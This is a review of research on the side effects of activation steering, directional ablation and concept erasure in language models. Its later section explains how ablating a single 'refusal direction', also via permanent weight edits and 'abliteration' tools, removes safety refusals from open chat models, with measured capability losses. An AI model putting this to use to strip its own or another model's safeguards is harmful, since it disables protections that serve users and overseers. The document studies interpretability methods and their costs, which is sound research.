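# Collateral damage from internal interventions: what ablation, steering and concept erasure do to the rest of a language model

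## How internal edits work and how their side effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people who want to change a model's behaviour rewrite its instructions, train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, or filter the text it learns from. These behavioural fixes don't require any knowledge of what happens inside the model. Interpretability researchers, who study those inner workings, have developed an alternative called internal intervention. They find the part of the model's internal state that accompanies a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, and strengthen, weaken or delete it. This needs little data and, in many forms, no training.

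Internal edits are also promoted as precise. Checking that claim requires measuring what else changes when someone removes a behaviour from inside a model, and whether an instruction in the prompt or extra training would have changed less. The target effect is how much the intended behaviour changed. A side effect is any change outside the target, and damage is a side effect for the worse.

### From a direction to an edit

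Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At every token position it carries a vector of 4,096 numbers through all of them, the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

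Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The layers pass information to one another only through these vectors, so a change at one layer can affect every layer after it.

Much of the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. A direction r is a vector of length one, and the dot product r·x measures how far an activation x extends along it. Researchers usually find r by taking a difference of means. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Dividing the result by its length gives r. The subtraction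 keeps every average difference between the two groups, including unintended ones. If the harmful instructions are also longer, or more often about chemistry, r will partly represent length and chemistry.

With r in hand there are two basic edits. Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x' = x + a r

where the number a is the steering strength. Directional ablation removes whatever x has along r:

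x' = x − r(r·x)

Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer, but they ablate at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer can write the direction back in. They also show that a permanent change to the weights does the same job as the ablation. Take each matrix W that writes into the residual stream (the embeddings, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps) and replace it with

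W' = W − r rᵀW

The residual stream is the sum of these matrices' outputs and any bias terms, so the biases need the same treatment. If none of these terms has a component along r, the sum has none.

### Why an edit spills over

A two-dimensional example shows the basic problem. Let the activation be x = (3, 4) and the target direction be r = (1, 0). Let u = (0.6, 0.8) be a second direction that later layers use for something worth keeping. Before any edit, the reading on r is 3 and the reading on u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

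Ablating r turns x into (0, 4). This reduces the reading on r to zero, as intended, but also lowers the reading on u from 5 to 3.2. Steering with a = 2 instead turns x into (5, 4) and raises the reading on u to 6.2, even though neither edit targets u.

The general rule follows from taking the dot product of u with the ablated vector:

u·x' = u·x − (r·x)(r·u)

Ablation shifts the reading on u by −(r·x)(r·u), here −3 × 0.6 = −1.8. Steering shifts it by a(r·u), here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Both vectors have length one, so r·u is the cosine of the angle between them, and only directions at right angles to r are unaffected. Steering shifts the reading by the same amount on every input, whereas ablation shifts it in proportion to r·x, so it hardly changes the reading on inputs where r·x is close to zero.

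Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually overlap very little. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, drew 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and compared each with a learned direction for resisting flattery. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014. Directions learned from real behaviours can overlap more, because those behaviours have components in common. For instance, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that steering changes how easily users can talk a model out of its safety training, and attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of the space involved in refusal.

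The rule is exact for readings at the edited layer but a poor guide to behaviour, because the later layers are not linear. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered each of seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at seven depths, and measured the effect on the other six. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two directions had a rank correlation of only 0.290 with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. When both were taken as absolute values, the correlation was 0.042, indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore weakly predicts the sign of a side effect and barely predicts its size.

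Part of the reason may be that an edit can do harm without any overlap. The layers after the edit were trained only on activations that occur when the model runs normally, and an edit can produce activations unlike those. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tested this by repairing steered activations. They trained a second network on a billion activations from web text so that it could generate realistic ones, then mixed each steered activation half and half with noise and used the network to turn the result into a more typical activation. In three steering tasks, this improved fluency at the same level of steering effect, so some of the damage came from implausible activations and not from the choice of direction. The activations may have become implausible because the steering vector often had to be at least as long as the activation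 itself to have the desired effect. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes similar damage in its equations, but as an assumption and not a finding.

Ablation has a similar problem. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that removing a component does harm. It deletes information that later layers needed, and it can also "spoof" those layers by giving them a replacement value that is misleading or inconsistent with their other inputs. Li and Janson replaced attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with constants. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the input, so differences in harm between constants come mostly from spoofing. For the median component, the least harmful constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero caused, which means that roughly nine-tenths of the apparent damage from zeroing was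 spoofing. The experiment used one small model on one sentence-completion task, and it removed whole components, whereas directional ablation removes a single direction. The same concern still applies to directional ablation, because if the reading on r is between 2 and 4 on all normal text, an ablated reading of 0 is also an unusual value.

### The measures and their blind spots

Researchers most often check for damage by comparing benchmark accuracy before and after the edit. They use MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to measure knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to measure arithmetic reasoning. In MMLU the model only has to give the right option more probability than the wrong ones, so an edit could ruin the model's writing without changing its score.

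An edit that preserves accuracy on one benchmark can still reduce it on another, as Raj found. For each combination of model, behaviour and steering direction (56 in all), he chose the strength with the largest target effect that kept losses on MMLU and two similar tests within 3 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K, which he did not use to choose the strength, then fell by 10.24 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 drops were individually distinguishable from statistical noise, which is unsurprising with 64 questions per test. The average is also less certain than it looks, because every combination was tested on the same 64 questions. One combination ended up with no steering. Of the other 55, only 44 stayed within the 3-point limit on new questions from the benchmarks used to choose the strength. With a limit of 1 point, 9 of 24 did, although Raj notes that his confidence bounds are strict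 enough to fail some harmless edits at that level.

MMLU can be more sensitive to side effects than other general tests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) ran three such tests on a steered Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and MMLU was the most sensitive. One method for making the model more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. That method is meant to change an activation only when it falls on the wrong side of a boundary, but in this model activations from neutral text fell there too.

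Cross-entropy needs no questions at all. It takes ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, and records how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

H = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

with the sum running over all T tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power H. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of a ten-sided die. In Raj's experiment, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, which corresponds to about 0.064 on the scale of H. That sounds mild next to 10 points of arithmetic. An average over 32,768 tokens can easily hide a few bad predictions, and one bad prediction in the middle of a calculation spoils the answer. The model also never has to continue from its own mistakes, because the text is somebody else's. And some rise is legitimate: *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors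 for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a model steered away from toxicity should find toxic text less probable.

KL divergence compares the edited model with the original directly. If p is the original model's probability for each possible next token v, and q the edited model's, then

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

The KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-word probabilities is zero when the edit hasn't changed them. If the original model split its probability evenly between two words and the edited model splits it 71 to 29, the divergence is about 0.1 nats. KL divergence can detect changes that no benchmark tests, but it doesn't show whether they are harmful. Replacing "big" with "large" can raise it as much as replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers also have to compute it on prompts unrelated to the edit's target, since otherwise it counts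 the intended effect as a side effect.

None of these measures cover text the model generates freely, so many researchers ask another language model to grade it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fluency scale of 0 (not fluent), 1 (noticeable errors or awkward phrasing) and 2 (at most minor problems). It scores separately whether the response addresses the instruction, because a steered model may write fluently about something else. The grader can also be unreliable. *SteerCheck* (Luo and colleagues) used an automatic judge for free-form answers, but the judge scored only 0.562 for agreement with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect, so Luo and colleagues based no conclusions on it. The worst outputs may never reach the judge. Some of Raj's steered models did not finish their responses even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and he removed 12 of 288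 sets of responses for this reason before grading. This was a sensible way to keep the scores comparable, but it excluded the most obvious breakdowns, all of which occurred in one of the four models.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Google's Gemma 7B, it declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute, but it misses refusals in unusual words and counts gibberish as compliance. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. None of the measures above tests this, so it needs a separate measure, usually expected calibration error.

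### Comparing like with like

Adding any large enough vector to the residual stream makes a model worse. To learn how much of a change is due to the chosen direction, researchers use a random-direction control, which repeats the edit with a random vector of the same length. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), random vectors moved the judged behaviour scores by about 0.007. The smallest side effect the study could detect was 0.10, and the typical significant one was about twice that, so these side effects were too large to come from the disturbance alone.

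Random directions can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.58 percentage points at high strength and by 7.81 at double that strength. The learned direction produced shifts of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. A comparison with only the unsteered model would have overstated or understated the learned direction's effect by several points, depending on its sign, because any push might have lowered the behaviour by that much. One random direction is also weak evidence about random directions in general, whereas Raj drew 20 for each setting.

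Equal length does not guarantee an equal dose, however. For small edits, Luo and colleagues show in *SteerCheck* that

KL ≈ ½ a² rᵀF r

where the matrix F records how sharply the next-token probabilities respond to a push in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of rᵀF r, and the one that the model barely responds to makes a flattering control. So they adjusted the strength of every direction separately until its KL on neutral prompts lay between 0.09 and 0.11, and only then compared effects. The learned direction passed: none of 320 random ones matched its average effect on the target behaviour.

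Luo and colleagues found a flaw in another popular control, a "meaningless" direction that many researchers build by shuffling the labels on the examples and recomputing the difference of means. A quarter of the directions the team built this way had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. A control that overlaps this much with the real direction can make a real effect look unspecific.

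A fair comparison between methods also requires that they change the target behavior by the same amount. Suppose someone wants to reduce flattery and has two methods to choose from. The numbers below are invented.

| Method (invented data) | Fall in flattering answers | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak setting | 20 points | 1 point |
| A, strong setting | 40 points | 6 points |
| B | 40 points | 3 points |

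At its weak setting, A does a third as much damage as B, but at the strength where it removes as much flattery as B, it does twice as much. Dividing the damage by the target effect doesn't fix the comparison at the weak setting. The ratio is 0.05 for A and 0.075 for B, so A still looks better, because in this example damage grows faster than the benefit. Real steering can behave like this. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the intended effect levelled off as the strength rose, while perplexity and repetition kept getting sharply worse.

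The remedy is to compare methods across a range of strengths, as Yang and colleagues do for 23 methods, or at least at a level of effect that both reach. A prompt has no adjustable strength, so in practice comparing an internal intervention with a prompt means tuning the intervention until its effect matches the prompt's, then measuring the damage at that setting.

Matching also depends on how one measures the target. Raj's strengths all came from a test with two answer options. When he let the models write freely and had a judge score the target behaviour from 0 to 4, flattery still moved in the direction of the steering, scoring 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way he steered. Two methods that affect the target equally on a multiple-choice test may therefore differ widely in conversation.

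### What steering papers have reported

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* says that many steering papers either do not measure degradation or measure it in ways that understate it. In the post's account of experiments at the research groups KASL and UCL DARK, steering consistently made models worse, often by a lot. The post also cites work by Stickland and colleagues in which steering harmed answers to complex questions. In some cases, the harm was as large as that from halving the compute used in the model's original training. The post recommends running small versions of popular benchmarks and checking perplexity on high-quality text.

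*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, found that only 35% of papers reported what happened to the model's capabilities. Papers that proposed a method rarely showed where it failed, and neutral tests often found weaknesses that the original papers had not made obvious. A second survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), adds that methods are hard to compare without a standard evaluation, especially when they are applied at different strengths. Both surveys date from early 2025, and several of the 2026 studies above measure side effects much more carefully.

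*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and still seldom with fine-tuning, the comparison that matters most to someone choosing a tool. The review nonetheless rates steering as commonly shown to be specific, meaning that it does little or no harm to the model's general ability, while it rates the evidence for prompting as "mixed". These ratings can only reflect what papers have reported, and in the 2025 count nearly two-thirds of papers reported nothing about capabilities.

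## Erasing part-of-speech information from language models

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that nobody can read a particular concept out of them. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved under what conditions a concept is gone and gave a formula for removing it with the smallest possible edit. They used this method to estimate how much language models depend on part of speech, meaning whether a word is a noun, a verb, a determiner and so on. They tested no behavioural fix, and it is hard to imagine a prompt that would stop a model from using grammatical categories. They also compared two ways of erasing part-of-speech information and found that one did far more damage than the other.

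### Why equal averages are enough

A linear classifier predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Belrose and colleagues count a concept as erased when no linear classifier can predict it better than a rule that always gives the same answer. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation.

If nouns and verbs have the same average activation, a linear classifier must also give them the same average score, because its average score on a group of words equals its score on the group's average activation. Individual nouns still get different scores, but under the usual (convex) penalties for wrong predictions, this variation can't reduce the average penalty. The classifier would do at least as well by giving every word the same score. If the average activations differ, a classifier can always achieve lower cross-entropy than any constant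 score by giving a small weight to the difference between them.

The average activation is the same for every label exactly when the labels have zero covariance with each coordinate of the activation, so erasure is a linear algebra problem with an exact solution.

### The smallest edit that works

The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

and it is easiest to read from right to left. Subtracting the mean activation μ ensures that the edit leaves the overall average where it was; skipping this step when the mean isn't zero causes errors of its own. The matrix W then "whitens" the result, which means that it rescales the space until activations vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the labels. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts what is left from the original activation.

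With two classes, it reduces to something close to directional ablation. If d is the difference of means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, then

r(x) = x − d (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Both methods move x along the difference of means, but the distance LEACE moves it depends on correlations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are identical when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

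An example from Belrose and colleagues shows why correlations matter. Let the first coordinate x₁ and the label z each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the second coordinate be x₂ = x₁ + z. All the information about the label is in x₂. An ordinary projection sets x₂ to zero, which changes the activation by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE sets x₂ equal to x₁, which reduces that average to 1. Both methods remove the label, but LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that is unrelated to it.

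No other edit that multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant can erase the information with a smaller mean squared change. This holds however one weights the directions when measuring distance, so one doesn't need to know which directions matter most to the model.

Earlier methods were cruder. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, deletes the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats. In BERT, an early Google model whose activations have 768 dimensions, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After those rounds, a classifier could still detect part of speech better than by guessing the most common class. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) deletes every direction that covaries with the labels in a single step. In its full form, SAL satisfies the same guarantee as LEACE, but it doesn't centre the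 activations or adjust for correlations between coordinates.

Although LEACE changes activations only slightly on average, in early runs it made activations at certain layers of some models grow until the computation failed. This never happened with SAL. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing in just enough of SAL's projection to stop the total variance from rising. Any such mixture still erases the concept.

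### Erasing the concept at every layer

The main experiment covered three LLaMA models from Meta and four Pythia models from EleutherAI. An automatic tagger labelled each word with its part of speech. Factual knowledge, which other researchers try to erase, doesn't come with a label on every word. Belrose and colleagues fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens and tested them on another 4 million.

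The researchers erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. Because an edit at one layer changes the inputs to later layers, they worked through the layers in order. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, applied it, ran the edited activations through to the second layer, and fitted it again there. Iterative nullspace projection does so much damage when used this way that the model outputs gibberish. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with as many dimensions as the subspace related to the part-of-speech labels.

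The results are the cross-entropy H converted to bits per byte of text. Each extra bit per byte halves the probability that the model typically gives to the next byte. The last column is for a predictor that predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
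| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion raised the loss by at most 0.09 bits, while LEACE raised it by between 1.04 and 2.93. Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They add that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. SAL raised the loss by 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE did. Both methods remove all the linear information about part of speech, so the extra increase must come from damage to something else.

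A crude erasure method can also mislead researchers about which layers of a model use a concept. When Belrose and colleagues edited BERT one layer at a time, iterative nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11.

### A needed concept or a damaged neighbour

There are two possible explanations for the worse predictions after LEACE: the model needed part-of-speech information, or the edit also damaged other features that share directions with it. The random control can't distinguish between them, because random directions overlap too little with learned ones to damage the same features. The comparison with SAL shows that LEACE did less unintended damage, but LEACE may still have done some.

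The last column of the table suggests that LEACE did a good deal of collateral damage. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could have fallen back on those frequencies, so the loss beyond that point (up to 0.91 bits) can't be due to the missing information. The edit must also have misled the later layers, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

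One possible reason is that part of speech is never absent, since every word has one. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, restricts LEACE to concepts that a text can lack, such as a symptom in a medical description, and calls erasure ill-defined for gender or occupation. LEACE gives nouns, verbs and determiners the same average activation, and the later layers may never have received input like this in training.

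Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, separated the two explanations more directly by giving the erased information back. If a model has lost only the concept, supplying the correct labels should restore its accuracy. If the edit has destroyed other information, the labels won't replace it. They erased 45 fine-grained parts of speech from BERT and measured how often it predicted the right word:

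| Method | After erasure | After deleting equally many random directions | With correct labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 70.96% | 94.01% | 96.83% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.60% | 4.86% | 92.23% |

The unedited model scored 94.12%. Iterative nullspace projection did less harm than random deletion on the same scale, so its low score is not evidence that BERT needs part of speech. LEACE passes both tests. However, the restored score is higher than the original, so the correct labels may have added information that the model had not computed, which could hide some damage. The restoration test also used a different output layer, which makes the first and last columns hard to compare exactly.

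The pattern of errors also suggests that LEACE does little general damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used it to erase 12 broad part-of-speech classes, accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points, but accuracy on nouns and verbs barely changed. General damage would probably have lowered accuracy more widely. In translation models, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that erasing syntax with LEACE only slightly reduced the ability to translate single words.

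Deleting a direction by ordinary projection also shrinks any useful direction that overlaps with it. If the cosine between the two is ρ, the useful direction keeps 1 − ρ² of its squared length. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a different linear edit can preserve the useful direction completely, but only by stretching some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99. SPLINCE, a method analysed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the labels of a single task. That task has to be chosen in advance, and usually nobody has a full list of what an edit might harm.

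### What linear erasure leaves behind

The LEACE guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that along some direction every noun has the value 0, half of all verbs have the value −1, and the other half have +1. Both classes average 0, so no linear classifier can separate them, but a classifier that uses the absolute value gets every word right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even this guarantee strictly applies only to the data used to fit the edit.

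In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much information about a concept survives linear erasure in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They applied LEACE to activations from the middle layer, then trained a small neural network to recover one of three concepts: flattery, gender or safety. On average, the network beat always guessing the most common answer by 18 to 19 percentage points. Results varied widely by concept, as linear erasure was enough to remove flattery but gender was much harder to remove.

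Avitan and colleagues' method starts with LEACE and a similar correction for covariances. It then repeatedly trains a network to find the concept and shifts each activation to lower that network's confidence, but only in directions in which similar unedited activations vary. In 32 of 39 combinations of model and concept, this brought recovery of the concept to within half a point of guessing, while recovery of a control concept (profession, for example, when the target was gender) fell by at most 3 points. A version without the restriction on directions did this in only 11. This fits the idea that edits do less harm when they keep activations realistic. However, the study checked only one control concept per dataset and used classifiers to measure both erasure and damage, so its results don't show how the edited models would write.

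More thorough erasure also has side effects. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) traced how performance on the main task falls as nonlinear erasure proceeds, and found that more capable models lose less. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) equalised the covariances of image classes as well as their averages, which required a different transformation for each class. Some networks trained on the edited images learned to recognise the transformations, and ended up with lower loss than on the original images. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier nonlinear methods as offering only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

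### Information and behaviour

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't keep it out of the next. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove one measured property of galaxies from a single layer, and after the next attention step the property was almost as easy to read as if it had never been erased. Belrose and colleagues avoided this by erasing at every layer, but a model can also use information that no linear classifier detects. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe concepts that the model kept using after training pushed them into a nonlinear form.

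Belrose and colleagues called for tests on narrower concepts, with measures of behaviour. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports some tests of this kind on BERT. LEACE passed 8 of 11 checks of whether an erasure affected the intended task and spared others. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on a test of logical inference from 59% to 45.7%, but on average across the deeper layers, erasing negation slightly improved performance on that test.

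The clearest example of the gap between information and behaviour is an experiment in the LEACE paper, in which a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's final layer, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasure also reduced the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognised members of a profession, from 0.198 to 0.084 on a summary measure across professions. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the difference rose to 0.158, even though the classifier was linear and the erasure had worked as promised. LEACE makes the average activations for men and women identical across the whole dataset, but the activations for male and female nurses can still differ, so a classifier can treat them differently.

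## Removing refusal by ablating one direction

Erasing parts of speech was bound to damage a language model, which uses them in every sentence. Refusal is a fairer test of whether an internal edit can remove one behaviour and leave the rest alone, because a model needs to refuse only occasionally. Arditi and colleagues ablated a single direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The models largely stopped refusing. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. On most tests of other abilities, the edited models did about as well as the originals.

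### Effects on knowledge and arithmetic

The table shows scores after the edit for the largest model in each family, with the point change in brackets. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.8 (+0.1) | 31.3 (−0.7) | 44.7 (−2.4) |
| Yi 34B | 73.5 (−1.4) | 65.5 (+0.5) | 51.9 (−3.5) |
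| Llama 2 70B | 63.1 (+0.1) | 54.5 (+1.5) | 51.8 (−1.0) |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8 (−0.1) | 90.8 (−0.4) | 59.5 (−2.3) |
| Qwen 72B | 76.5 (−0.7) | 76.3 (+0.8) | 55.0 (−1.4) |

MMLU changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points and GSM8K by −0.7 to +1.5, while TruthfulQA fell in every model. Across all 13 models, the average loss was 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.8 on GSM8K. More than half of the average GSM8K loss came from Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points, about an eighth of its original score. It also lost 2.0 points on MMLU. Yi 34B had significant losses on MMLU and on a test of common sense, both under 1.5 points. Most of the other changes outside TruthfulQA were too small to tell from noise.

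Arditi and colleagues ran these tests without the formatting that normally separates a user's turn from the model's, following the practice of a public leaderboard. They had found the direction on prompts with that formatting, so the scores may not reflect exactly what the edit does in a conversation. But on a small sample of harmless requests in the usual format, they could barely tell the edited Llama 3 8B from the original, and many answers were identical.

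### The fall on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. A one-point fall in one model could easily be noise, but a fall in every model is unlikely to be. In each of the five families, smaller models lost more. Qwen's losses, for instance, shrank from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters to 1.4 at 72 billion. The largest models lost 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.2 for the whole set, so looking only at them understates the damage.

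Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the questions fall into categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. In their example, the question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise and answered that no conclusive evidence supports it. The edited model answered that there was no definitive proof, but suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth.

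Refusing a request and rejecting a false premise are both ways of not going along with the user, and a model may use the same direction for both. If so, deleting the direction more gently would not prevent the damage. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work by Yang and colleagues in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards also lowered its TruthfulQA score, which suggests that the fall comes more from losing refusal than from the method used to remove it. If this explanation is right, the losses should be concentrated in sensitive topics. Scores by category would test that, but Arditi and colleagues give only one example. The fall counts as damage whatever its cause, because someone who wants fewer refusals hasn't asked for a model that is more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

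The edit may also have made one model worse at describing its own behaviour. Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B five requests and asked which it would reject. The edited model picked the same three as the original, even though it now rarely refused anything, and its explanations were incoherent. One explanation, for example, was that it would reject a request because the request was a factual question. The evidence is a single exchange, and none of the study's benchmarks test for this problem.

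### Comparing ablation with subtraction and fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues also removed refusals from Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning and by activation steering, which here subtracts the difference of means from every activation at one layer. All three methods reduced refusals to 1% or less, so their side effects can be compared at nearly the same refusal rate. The table gives the cross-entropy H on three kinds of harmless text.

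| Method | Web text | Answers from an instruction dataset | The original model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

On the original model's own answers, ablation raised the loss by 0.018, fine-tuning by 0.078 and subtraction by 0.246. In all 13 models, subtraction raised this loss at least six times as much as ablation did.

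The difference comes from what each edit does to harmless inputs. Suppose harmful inputs have a reading of 3 along the direction and harmless ones a reading of 0. Ablation sets both to 0, so the harmless ones don't change. Subtracting 3 also brings the harmful ones to 0, but it pushes the harmless ones to −3, where no normal input lies. Arditi and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted activations from Gemma 7B.

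Ablation also changed the model less than fine-tuning did, which favours the internal edit, but the evidence comes from one model and one training run, and it measures change more than damage. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the instruction dataset, and Arditi and colleagues suspect this happened because the training answers resembled those in the dataset. A model that has learned a new style will also assign lower probability to its old answers, even if its reasoning is no worse. The comparison covers only refusals and cross-entropy, and benchmark scores for the fine-tuned model would help to show whether fine-tuning damaged it. Arditi and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues in which prompts designed to get round refusals reduced performance, but they did not measure that effect alongside the effect of ablation.

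### How much of the low damage was selected

A model has many candidate refusal directions, because the difference of means varies with the layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues ablated each candidate on 32 harmless instructions and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They discarded any direction with a divergence of 0.1 or more before choosing directions for the main experiments.

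This was a reasonable way to find a usable edit, and because the benchmarks played no part in the choice, the scores are a fair test of the selected directions. But the damage is low partly because of that selection, so the scores don't show how much damage a typical difference of means would do.

The filter is also narrow, because it checks only the first token of the answer. The 13 chosen directions had divergences between 0.014 and 0.092, but a lower divergence did not mean a smaller loss of capability. Llama 2 13B had the highest divergence and lost 0.3 points on GSM8K, whereas Qwen 7B, at 0.069, lost 6.3. A small change to the first token is weak evidence that a calculation running for a hundred more tokens will be unaffected. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, likewise reports that low first-token divergence did not guarantee a small loss of capability.

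Losses vary even more across implementations of the edit. Young (2025) compared four tools in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*. The change in GSM8K score ranged from a gain of 1.51 points, barely more than one standard error, to a loss of 18.81 points, depending on the tool and the model.

### When zero is not a neutral value

Ablation has little effect on harmless inputs only if their activations already have a component close to zero along the ablated direction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing guarantees this, because typical activations often lie far from the origin.

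They ran into the problem with a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. After plain ablation, the model produced a string of digits, punctuation and word fragments. Marshall and colleagues inspected its activations and concluded that the edit was far too strong for this model, although it had not been for Llama 2. Their correction sets the reading to its average on harmless inputs:

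x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

where m is the average harmless activation. With the added term, the recurrent model wrote coherent text again. The published evidence for the breakdown is one sample of output and the researchers' own inspection, so it establishes that plain ablation can fail badly but not how often.

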